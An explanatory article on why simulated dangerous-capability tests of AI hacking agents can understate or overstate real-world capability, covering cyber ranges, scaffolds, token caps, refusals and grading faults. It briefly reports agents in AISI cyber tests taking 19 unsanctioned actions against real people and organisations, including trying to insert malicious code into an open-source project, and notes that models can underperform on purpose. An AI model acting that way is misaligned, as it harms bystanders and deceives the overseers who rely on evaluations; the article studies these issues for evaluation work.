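# When Simulated Tests Understate or Overstate Dangerous AI Capability

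## What a simulated test measures and how it can be wrong

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether an AI model can do things that would cause serious harm if the model were misused, such as breaking into a company's network or guiding someone through making a pathogen. AI developers and governments run these tests. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, runs them and often gets access to new models before the public does. Letting a model attack a real hospital or bank would be irresponsible, so testers mostly use a simulated environment, which is an artificial setting that stands in for the real world, such as a mock company network.

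*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, says such a test should measure what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. How much the model helps depends on what the actor can already do. A gang with money but no skilled hackers gains a great deal from a model that can hack, while a state agency with its own hackers gains less. In a dangerous-capability test, the testers order the model to attack and see how far it gets. Researchers use other tests to study what a model would choose to do if left alone.

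### Agents, capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

To test whether a model can hack a computer, and not only answer questions about hacking, testers run it as an agent, which is a model that uses tools to act over many steps. The model writes a command, software runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. This loop repeats, sometimes for hours. The software that supplies the tools, stores the memory and runs the loop is called the scaffold.

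Models read and write in tokens, chunks of text that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. The token budget is the number of tokens a model may read and write before the testers stop the run. Long runs also strain the scaffold's memory. The scaffold in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the older part of a run with a summary once the text passed 130,000 tokens, so an agent that needed a detail missing from the summary had to find it again. An affordance is anything the agent can use, such as a tool, internet access or human help. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, for instance by improving the prompt or the scaffold.

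The simplest common test of hacking is the capture-the-flag task, a security exercise that people also play as a competitive game. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the agent connects to a vulnerable server, finds a hidden string (the flag) and submits it. A computer can grade the attempt by comparing two strings, but this convenient format sacrifices realism. Ghanem said that most of these tasks test skills only on Linux servers. They use at most a handful of machines that can all reach one another, with few false leads and rarely any decent monitoring for intruders.

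A cyber range is closer to a real break-in. It is a simulated network of several machines that an attacker must work through in many steps, applying what it learns in one part of the network to another and backtracking when a lead fails. AISI's ranges start after the attacker has gained a foothold in the network, so they don't test its ability to gain one, for example by tricking an employee into revealing a password.

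### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones imitates an attack on a corporate network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a network of about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The experts who built the range arranged its weaknesses into a planted path, a chain that deliberately provides a route to the goal. The range has no active defender, meaning a person or AI that watches for an intrusion and responds while it is under way, and agents are not penalized for setting off alarms.

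In April 2026 AISI ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through the range ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over the whole network in three of those runs, which no model had done before. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which test one skill at a time, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

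Three in ten is a success rate, while the average of 22 steps measures progress, which is harder to interpret when a run stops short of the goal. AISI cautions that when a run stalls, the record alone is not enough to tell whether the model lacked the skill for that step or the ability to keep a long operation going. A stall also leaves the later steps untested. In April, Mythos Preview failed on another AISI range, Cooling Tower, which concerns industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. The failure was therefore little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

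Models have since gone well past these scores. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that by December two more OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. Zero Energy is a much harder AISI range with no planted path. The April result is still convenient to reason from because it is well away from both 0 and 100%, and it is easy to see how the range differs from a real network.

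### Bias and chance

A test result can only be right or wrong as an estimate of what the model can do in a target setting, which is the real attacker, resources and victim that a claim about the model refers to. For example, the target setting might be a gang with one stolen password and $10,000 to spend, trying to take over the network of a 50-person accounting firm. The claim "the model can hack" doesn't describe a target setting because it leaves out the attacker, resources and victim.

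Let $\theta$ be the share of attempts that would succeed in the target setting, and $X$ the share of test runs that succeed. Then

$$\text{bias} = E[X] - \theta$$

where $E[X]$ is the expected test result, the average that testers would get if they could repeat the test without end. If the bias is negative, the result is an understatement, lower than the model's success would be in the target setting. If it is positive, the result is an overstatement.

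Medical statisticians have long faced the same problem, because the patients in a trial usually differ somewhat from those a health service has to treat. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) splits the error into two parts, both of which the formula includes. Internal bias is the gap between a study as carried out and an ideal version of the same study. External bias is the gap between that ideal version and the target setting. A tool that keeps crashing during a cyber test causes internal bias. The lack of defenders in The Last Ones causes external bias whenever the target has defenders, as a bank does, even though the range worked as AISI designed it.

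Chance is a separate source of error. The same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, because models choose their words partly at random and one different command early on can change the rest of the attack. Bjarnason and colleagues (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recorded 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that repeated runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. An ambiguous instruction or a slow connection can also change the outcome, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) treats a score as a function of the task, the agent, the environment and the scorer.

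Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a long-run rate from about 7% to about 65%. For the same reason, the rise from three completions to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview is weak evidence of improvement. Two identical models with a true rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, where the older one had failed, and that makes a real improvement much more likely. Detecting small differences takes far more data. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about nine runs of every task, and a gain of one point takes about 36.

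More runs reduce random error but not bias. At a long-run rate of 30%, the standard error falls from about 14 percentage points with ten runs to about 1.4 with a thousand, but a thousand runs without a defender contain no more information about defenders than ten do. Turner and colleagues say that when researchers suspect bias, it is misleading to report an interval that covers only random error. When they allowed for bias in eight studies of a preventive treatment for pregnant women, the combined estimate changed by only about 10%, but its variance almost tripled.

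Repeating a test on one network also doesn't show how the model would do on other networks. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its work on evaluation statistics, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The Last Ones is a single network, so ten runs on it measure how consistent a model is on that network. Measuring how much success varies between small companies would take many ranges, and AISI had two in May 2026.

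### One score and two victims

Suppose the long-run success rate of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones is 30%. An attacker already has a foothold in the network of a small firm with old software and no security staff. He can pay for more than 100 million tokens, write a better scaffold and step in by hand when the agent gets stuck. He might succeed 60% of the time, so the bias would be 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30, an understatement. The same attacker might succeed 5% of the time against a bank whose security team watches the network day and night and cuts off any machine that behaves oddly. The bias would then be 0.30 − 0.05 = +0.25, an overstatement. The 60% and the 5% are invented, but the sign would flip for any pair of rates on either side of 30%, even though the model and the test stay the same. A claim that a test is "too easy" or "too hard" is therefore incomplete unless it names the victim.

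In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own, once somebody has gained access to the network. It could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Even the claim about weak systems depends on their being vulnerable. A small firm may have poor security but lack a chain of weaknesses as complete as the one AISI planted, and a success rate of three in ten could be too high an estimate for that firm.

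### What weakens the agent and what weakens the target

Most differences between a test and the real world affect either the agent or its target. Missing tools, faulty test software and tight limits on tokens or attempts lower the result because they make the agent weaker than it would be if a real attacker were using it. A planted attack path, a small and tidy network and the absence of defenders make the target easier to attack than a real one, which raises the result.

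This sorting is a good first guess, but it has exceptions. A fault in the test can help the agent and raise the result. This happened in Zero Energy, where, according to Help Net Security, a misconfigured router let the models start from a better position than AISI had intended. AISI's ranges also grant the agent a foothold at the start. That is an unrealistic advantage if the test is meant to represent an outsider who still has to get in, but not if the attacker has already bought a working password.

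A simulated target can also be harder to attack than a real one. Zero Energy lacked the real users and forgotten old machines that give attackers openings on most company networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

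### Lower and upper bounds

A lower bound on a model's capability is a level the model at least reaches, and an upper bound is a level it does not exceed. An upper-bound safety claim is the claim that a model cannot do a given harmful thing, or cannot do it well enough to matter.

A single genuine success shows that a model can do a task in that setting. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a low score may reflect the set-up of the test rather than the model, and they present their own scores as a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit.

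A test result is a lower bound on capability only for settings no harder than the one in the test. In December AISI said that its Zero Energy findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The NCSC cautioned that the same findings do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Both statements can be true, because the score is a lower bound on the models' ability to attack a network like Zero Energy, where no security team was on watch, and could greatly overstate their ability to attack a company with a good security team.

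The possibility that a test understates a model's real success weakens a claim that the model is not dangerous, while the possibility that it overstates that success weakens a claim that the model is dangerous.

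## Missing tools and faulty test software

An agent can use only what its testers provide, and they may leave out hacking software, internet access or a human helper that a real attacker would have. If the scaffold or the grading software breaks, the testers may also record a failure that has little to do with the model's skill.

### RAND's two tests of the same challenges

RAND, an American research organisation, ran the same hacking challenges twice, first with people and later with a coding agent. AISI commissioned the first study, a randomised trial reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked steps that made up a complete attack. Half the participants could consult chatbots based on AI models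 of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI.

The differences in completion rates between people with and without AI were mostly not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. A trial of this size can miss a real benefit. Even if all 157 people had attempted the same chain, half of them with AI, and success rates had been near 50%, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 16 points. It would be wider for novices alone, so an 18-point gain among them could be real and still not be statistically significant.

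RAND then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the newer models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total model fees. The people in the trial had eight hours. The researchers gave Claude Code simple prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and stepped in only to work around commands that never finished.

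A chatbot user has to run each suggested command, read the output and decide what to report back. A novice may mistype the command or leave out the one line of output that matters. Claude Code runs the commands and reads the output itself, so it doesn't depend on the novice for these steps. Not having Claude Code probably explains some of the gap between the two results, but we can't tell from these studies how much, because the models had also improved and the people using Claude Code were RAND's own staff, not recruited volunteers. The two RAND studies didn't test Opus 4.1 inside Claude Code on the same challenges, which would have isolated the effect of the tool, or give new volunteers Opus 4.6 as a chatbot, which would have isolated the effect of the better model.

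The second study also has a flaw that raises its result. One model found progress that a different model had made on the target in an earlier run, and used it to save time and money. In a clean test, every agent would start from an untouched system. Sperisen and colleagues also treat the episode as a warning about real attacks, because a company may only partly repair a system after a break-in, and an agent could continue from where the last intruder stopped.

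The 2025 trial ended in January 2026, and the re-test describes AI capabilities as of April. Anyone who read the trial as an upper bound on what AI could do for novices was therefore out of date after about three months. The trial may still have been a sound measure of how much chatbots helped people in late 2025.

A trial in biology had a similar result with chatbots, but the tool its participants lacked is harder to supply. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled a procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, against 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference well within chance. A coding agent can do most of the work of hacking, which consists almost entirely of typing commands, but it can't handle a pipette. The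 leap between RAND's two studies is therefore little evidence of how soon novices in a laboratory will see a similar one.

### Hacking tools, internet access and human help

A cleaner way to measure the value of tools is to keep the model fixed and change only the computer it works on. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* compared agents on Ubuntu, an ordinary version of Linux, with agents on Kali Linux, a version for security testers, set up with more than 100 hacking tools. Using Kali raised the success rate by 9.5 percentage points, or 19 more of the benchmark's 200 capture-the-flag tasks. On Kali, however, automatically written prompts and tips for each type of task often lowered the score.

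Much smaller omissions can also matter. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, improved performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing Python packages missing from the default set-up. An attacker who saw an error about a missing package would quickly install it, but an agent in a test often can't because the testers have cut it off from the internet.

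Testers have good reasons to cut off internet access. AISI ran some of its cyber tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to see the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents then took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. None caused real harm. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, AISI is now introducing constant monitoring and tighter internet controls.

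Those controls on internet access protect bystanders, but they could also cause later tests to understate what an agent can do. A criminal's agent can download a new tool, read the manual for an unfamiliar device or look up a flaw published the day before. How much this matters depends on the task. An agent that already has every tool it needs for a simulated network loses little without internet access. Access can also inflate a score, since agents sometimes find published solutions to the test's tasks.

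Human help is the affordance with the least evidence. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of 41 people at a live hacking contest, notes that existing evaluations have mostly measured how well AI solves challenges alone. A real attacker can watch the agent and interrupt it when it repeats a command that has already failed. In RAND's re-test, the human contribution was smaller still and needed no security knowledge. This suggests that even an unskilled person can remove some failures that would end an unattended run.

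### When testers give the agent too much

Tests can also overstate an agent's capability by giving it things that a real attacker would lack. In AISI's cyber tests, a disabled safety filter is an unrealistic advantage if the test is meant to represent a member of the public with an ordinary account, but not if it represents an attacker who has found a way round the filter. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up requests. The filters therefore slowed them down, and a test without filters would not measure that delay.

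A test can also help the agent too much by giving it information. AISI has published sample instructions representative of its private capture-the-flag tasks. One sample gives the agent the target machine, the port the vulnerable service is listening on, and the location of the service's source code. A real attacker would also have the code if the target were open-source software, but someone attacking a company's private software usually wouldn't, and would first have to work out which of many services was worth attacking.

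In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the security companies Wiz Research and Irregular built ten challenges modelled on valuable real-world flaws and tried three models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents were generally highly proficient when directed at a target, but they did worse when the task was less directed and more realistic. This is some evidence that a success rate from the directed version would overstate how well the same agents do for an attacker who begins with only a company's name.

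Test software can also help agents by confirming their answers. AISI's agents could submit as many flags as they liked, and the software reported each time whether the flag was correct. An attacker in a real network gets no such confirmation when he finds a file that might be valuable. In other attacks success is obvious, because an intruder who gains administrator privileges can see that he has them.

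### How a fault becomes a recorded failure

Most agent tests reduce hours of activity to a pass or a fail, so a run can fail for reasons that don't appear in the final score.

A badly formatted tool call is the simplest example. The model has to write each command in a fixed format that includes the tool's name. If it leaves out a bracket or describes the command in prose, the scaffold can't run it. A good scaffold returns a clear error so the model can try again, but a poor one crashes or keeps replying with a general request to continue until the run reaches its limit. In either case, the grader finds no flag and records a zero.

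AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* shows how testers can check for this. AISI ran nine models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with ten attempts at each, and analysed all 6,390 transcripts. Three of the older models included a tool call in fewer than 75% of their messages. The scaffold answered each of the other messages with a prompt to continue, which used up tokens and cluttered the model's context. The wasted tokens matter because AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that success on its cyber ranges rises steadily with the number of tokens. Very few of the tool calls that the models did make had formatting errors, so a more forgiving tool-call parser would not have fixed the problem, which was that the models stopped calling tools.

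An agent can also fail because a process hangs. Suppose it starts a program that waits for a password. Nobody types one, so the scaffold keeps waiting for the program's output, and the agent can't send another command before time runs out. A well-built scaffold stops the program after a minute or two and reports this to the model. In RAND's re-test, a person did this instead. If RAND had left the agent unattended, some of the agent's successes might have become failures even though the model was the same.

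A refusal also scores zero. One model in the AISI study, which AISI calls B4, did not engage with the task at all in at least 30% of its attempts. These runs were about 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in them apologized in some form for not complying. B4 typically entered the apology through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The grader compared each apology with the correct flag, found no match, and let the run continue. Other models tried for a while and then gave up, either declaring the task impossible or asking the user for help.

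AISI could not say whether B4 would have solved more tasks if it had tried. The size of the possible error has limits, though. Let $X$ be the share of all attempts that the model passed and $r$ the share that it refused. If $p$ is the share it would have passed by trying every time, and trying more often wouldn't have changed its other attempts, then

$$X \leq p \leq X + r$$

The lower limit is the success rate if every refused attempt would have failed, and the upper limit is the rate if every one would have succeeded. If a model passed 20% of its attempts (an invented figure) and refused 30% (the minimum that AISI found for B4), its success rate without refusals could be anywhere from 20% to 50%. If it refused at random, regardless of difficulty, the best estimate would be 0.20 / 0.70, or about 29%. A range that wide could include a developer's threshold for calling a model dangerous.

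Whether refusals make a result too low again depends on the target setting. An attacker using the same model through the same service may meet the same refusals but can rephrase the request or switch models, while an automated test repeats the same prompt until the tokens run out. A model can also underperform deliberately, and a final score doesn't distinguish that from a lack of ability.

Strict grading can mark a correct answer as a failure. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the team that runs the benchmark, explains that the benchmark's designers ran each task by hand three times and accepted answers within a range calculated from those results, to allow for rounding and small random variation. When all three results were identical, there was no variation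 to calculate a range from, and the grader rejected an answer that differed only in its last decimal places. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions, and the grader accepted only one of the valid readings.

In some cases, the grader never runs. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined a customer-service test in which an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. The software graded a run only when the conversation formally ended. One general-purpose agent tended to finish its work, send a closing message and exit, which did not count as an ending. The software graded 51% of this agent's runs and recorded the rest as failures. It graded 98% of the runs by an agent built for the benchmark.

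### The size of the errors

Kirgis and colleagues collected many such cases. They used log analysis, which means finding out why an agent passed or failed by reading the record of everything it received, did and produced. They report that errors in using tools account for more than half of the failed tasks in many agent evaluations.

If an agent fails 60% of its tasks and tool errors account for half of those failures, fixing every tool error could raise its success rate from 40% to at most 70%. The real gain would be smaller, because some of those runs would fail later for another reason. Some tool errors are also the model's own fault. A model that repeatedly gives a hacking program the wrong instructions lacks a skill that an attacker needs, so those failures should count against it.

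Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks that the research organisation METR uses to measure AI agents, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. They don't say whether the 16% is relative or in percentage points. For a model with a recorded score of 50%, a relative correction would give 58%, while a correction of 16 percentage points would give 66%.

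The other example is a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. The benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists 77.78% with automatic grading and 95.5% after people checked the answers, so the error was about 17 percentage points, or 23% of the automatic score. It came from eight tasks with faulty grading and one that had become impossible because a dataset had disappeared from the internet.

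These grading errors lower the scores of strong models most. When the designers built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20% and rarely got far enough to expose a fault in the grader. Opus 4.5 often solved tasks by correct methods that the designers had not expected, and the grader marked the results wrong. Such errors are especially a problem in dangerous-capability tests, where the strongest models matter most, because a test that worked well for last year's models may understate what this year's can do.

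Capture-the-flag tasks probably suffer less from strict grading, because a hidden string is easier to grade than a scientific result, but they have other faults. *CyberEvolver* (2026) excluded 8 of the 200 tasks in one popular set because they would not start reliably. With those tasks included, a perfect agent could have scored only 96% whenever all eight failed to start. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks in its own set and changed the definitions of 40 more, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily pass without solving the problem.

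Faults in a test can also raise scores, and testers who look only at failures will miss them. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed a version of the airline customer-service test and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. They measured how often 13 agents succeeded at a task on all five of five attempts. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that agents met this standard on only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks. But the AI models that helped with the review had written instructions to skip any run already marked as a success. A review designed this way can't uncover wrongly recorded passes, only wrongly recorded failures.

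Liu's correction has a similar complication. Grading the missing runs raised the general-purpose agent's accuracy from 30% to 43%, closing the published 13-point gap with the specialised agent. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes as long as it leaves the database unchanged, even if it does nothing. On tasks that required a change to the database, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. That gain is better evidence of hidden skill, because every newly passed run contained the required change. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the error within five weeks.

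Testers could avoid part of the problem by labelling technical failures separately. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. An agent passed if it behaved safely, and the testers marked a run "NA" if a technical failure made its behaviour impossible to judge. But they still calculated the pass rate by dividing passes by all tasks, so each "NA" lowered the rate and made the agent look less safe. In a hacking test, the same calculation would make the agent look less dangerous. Reporting the share of runs that the software graded, as Liu recommends, would show readers the size of the problem in either case.

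### The same model in different scaffolds

A scaffold can work as intended and still limit a model's performance. The CORE-Bench team compared the same Claude models in its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and in Claude Code. The scores below predate the team's corrections to the grading.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
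| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 percentage points, twice as much as the later correction of the grading did. Opus 4.1 scored 9 points lower with Claude Code, so no single scaffold was best for every model. With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.1 outscored Opus 4.5, and a government that tested both models that way would have concluded that the newer one was less capable. The CORE-Bench team did not know why Opus 4.5 improved so much with Claude Code. It suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions that helped weaker models hindered a stronger one.

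Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, made a more systematic comparison, testing five models in three scaffolds on general assistant tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The largest gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks. The gap for GPT-5.5 on the same tasks was 6 points. Starace had predicted in advance that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this.

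A defect in the test software crashed about a fifth of the Opus runs in the two better scaffolds, and Starace left those runs out when he calculated the 28-point gap. When he counted all crashed runs as wrong answers, the gap fell to 14 points. The worst scaffold also used a different web tool from the other two, so part of the gap may come from the tool rather than from how the scaffold organised the work.

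Evidence from hacking tasks supports the same conclusion but is less precise. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, report that matching the right model with the right scaffold improved results by up to 2.6 times in contests where agents attack opponents and defend their own systems. That ratio could describe a rise from 10% to 26% or from 30% to 78%. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops its own hacking scaffold and so has an interest in showing that scaffolds matter.

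### What an attacker could add for $36

Testers often use one fixed scaffold, but an attacker can keep improving his. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much someone could improve an agent on a small budget. They allowed eight hours on one H100, a chip commonly used for AI. Renting the chip for that long cost less than $36. They also ruled out help from human experts or stronger models, so all improvement had to come from the agent's own attempts and feedback on whether those attempts had worked.

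The agent's performance rose by more than 40% in relative terms. The unimproved agent solved 58% of the tasks on a single try, so the improved agent solved about 81% or more, a rise of at least 23 percentage points. Several kinds of adjustment helped, including repeated attempts, changes to the instructions and further training of the model on its own successes.

Part of the gain comes from comparing one attempt with several. The comparison is fair when an attacker can start again from the same position, for instance when cracking a stolen file on his own computer. It is less fair when failed attempts leave traces, since a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords and a company may block an intruder's address. Wei and colleagues found that the gains from a small budget were largest where the attacker could start again, and they recommend assessing the two situations separately.

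The 40% gain is a poor guide to current models. The experiment used one open model with 32 billion parameters and 36 tasks from a contest for high-school students. A model that already solves 90% of such tasks cannot improve by 40%, and on harder tasks the same effort might produce a larger gain or almost none. The result better supports a more modest conclusion, that a tester who has spent only a few dollars on improving an agent has no grounds for calling its score the maximum. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers keep increasing the number of attempts and the length of runs until the score stops rising, and publish the evidence that it has stopped.

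### Do real attackers have poor scaffolds too?

Attackers also struggle with broken software. A criminal's agent can hang or refuse, and he may have neither the time nor the skill to find out why. If his scaffold is as bad as the tester's, the test doesn't understate his chances, and fixing its faults would make it overstate them. This objection is right for some target settings. The novices in RAND's trial had hours of access to leading models and mostly failed. Laboratory tests with a perfect scaffold would have predicted their results poorly.

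The objection is weaker when good scaffolds are easy to obtain. Claude Code is a commercial product, and Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install it could have solved their challenges. Adapting an existing scaffold doesn't take long either. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes a tournament in which one team spent about 500 hours building its own system, while another spent 17 hours improving the prompts for existing ones. A hobbyist could do 17 hours of work in a weekend, and a ransomware gang could easily spare the time. A skilled person who builds a good scaffold can also share or sell it, so others can use it without having that skill.

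Time matters as much as the attacker's skill. A test lasts a few days or weeks, but people may use the model for years. Opus 4.5's recorded score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% within about two weeks of the first published result, with no change to the model, because an outside researcher tried another scaffold and noticed errors in the grading. A developer that offers a model only through its own service can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if a new scaffold makes it dangerous. It can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded, so a test of such a model has to allow for scaffolds that don't exist yet.

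## Limits on time, tokens and attempts

An agent with good tools and a reliable scaffold can still fail because its testers stop it too soon. Testers limit the tokens it may use, the turns it may take (usually one command each), the hours it may run or the money it may spend. These limits keep tests affordable and make results easier to compare. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that the limits used to make little difference, because older models soon got stuck or lost track of their work, and a bigger budget mostly added expense. Bigger budgets began to help more with models released in November 2025.

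### How a limit turns an unfinished run into a failure

If an agent succeeds after 4 million tokens, the tester learns how many it needed, but if he stops it at 10 million, he learns only that it needed more or would never have succeeded. Statisticians call such an observation censored. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents: if an agent needs $T$ steps and the tester stops it after $C$, the tester observes only the smaller of the two. A pass-or-fail score hides this by counting the interrupted run as an ordinary failure.

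An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose an agent would solve a task on every run if nobody stopped it. The tokens it needs follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithm follows a bell curve. The median is 10 million tokens and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1. With a cap of $C$ million tokens, the share of runs that succeed is

$$F(C) = \Phi(\ln C - \ln 10)$$

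where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A cap of 2.5 million tokens records a success rate of about 8%, and a cap of 50 million records about 95%. The table adds a shorter and a longer task, which the agent would also always solve in the end.

| Median tokens needed | Success with a 2.5-million cap | Success with a 50-million cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 82% | over 99% |
| 10 million | 8% | 95% |
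| 100 million | under 1% | 24% |

A tester who used the smaller cap would conclude that the agent was good at short tasks and hopeless at long ones.

Real tasks seem to follow the same pattern. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compares the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it, across 211 software tasks and 78 capture-the-flag tasks. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time. The fitted exponent was between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

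The time a task takes an expert is only loosely related to the number of tokens a model needs. AISI reported in May that Mythos Preview solved its six longest capture-the-flag tasks on every attempt under a cap of only 2.5 million tokens, although each would take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap, so the cap probably caused all its failures on that task.

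Agents also fail because they lack a skill. If $s$ is the share of runs that would eventually succeed, and $F(C)$ is the fraction of those that finish within the cap $C$, the measured success rate is $s \times F(C)$ and the test misses $s \times (1 - F(C))$. A score of 8% could therefore come from a slow agent that would always succeed with enough tokens, or from a fast one that succeeds in 8% of runs and would never succeed in the rest. Testers can distinguish the two by plotting success against tokens used. The slow agent's curve is still rising at the cap, so its score is a lower bound, while the fast agent's curve flattens long before the cap.

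Testers can't solve the problem by leaving out interrupted runs. If an agent succeeded quickly once and hit the cap nine times, dropping those nine runs would raise its score from 10% to 100%. Leaving a run out is more reasonable when it was stopped by something unrelated to the agent's progress. For example, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 11 runs that finished, and that an infrastructure problem cut one other run short.

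A lower cap could have hidden successes on the same range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, but Help Net Security reports that the median run took 73.1 million tokens and 15.4 hours. A cap of 50 million tokens would have stopped at least half of those runs, unless the model had used fewer tokens under a tighter limit. GPT-6 Astra was slower, with a median of 42.6 hours, so a 24-hour limit would have stopped at least six of its 11 successful runs.

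### What AISI found when it raised the limits

For the March study, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than testers normally allow: 50 million tokens in AISI's tests and 1,000 turns in Irregular's. The newer models used 10 to 50 times the usual budget productively. Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow capture-the-flag cyber tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

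Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5 points for each of between four and five doublings, so the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per run. Even so, AISI paid only about $10 for an average run at the 50-million limit and less than $60 for the most expensive. Such budgets are costly for testers because they need to run many tasks several times each, which an attacker with one victim in mind doesn't need to do.

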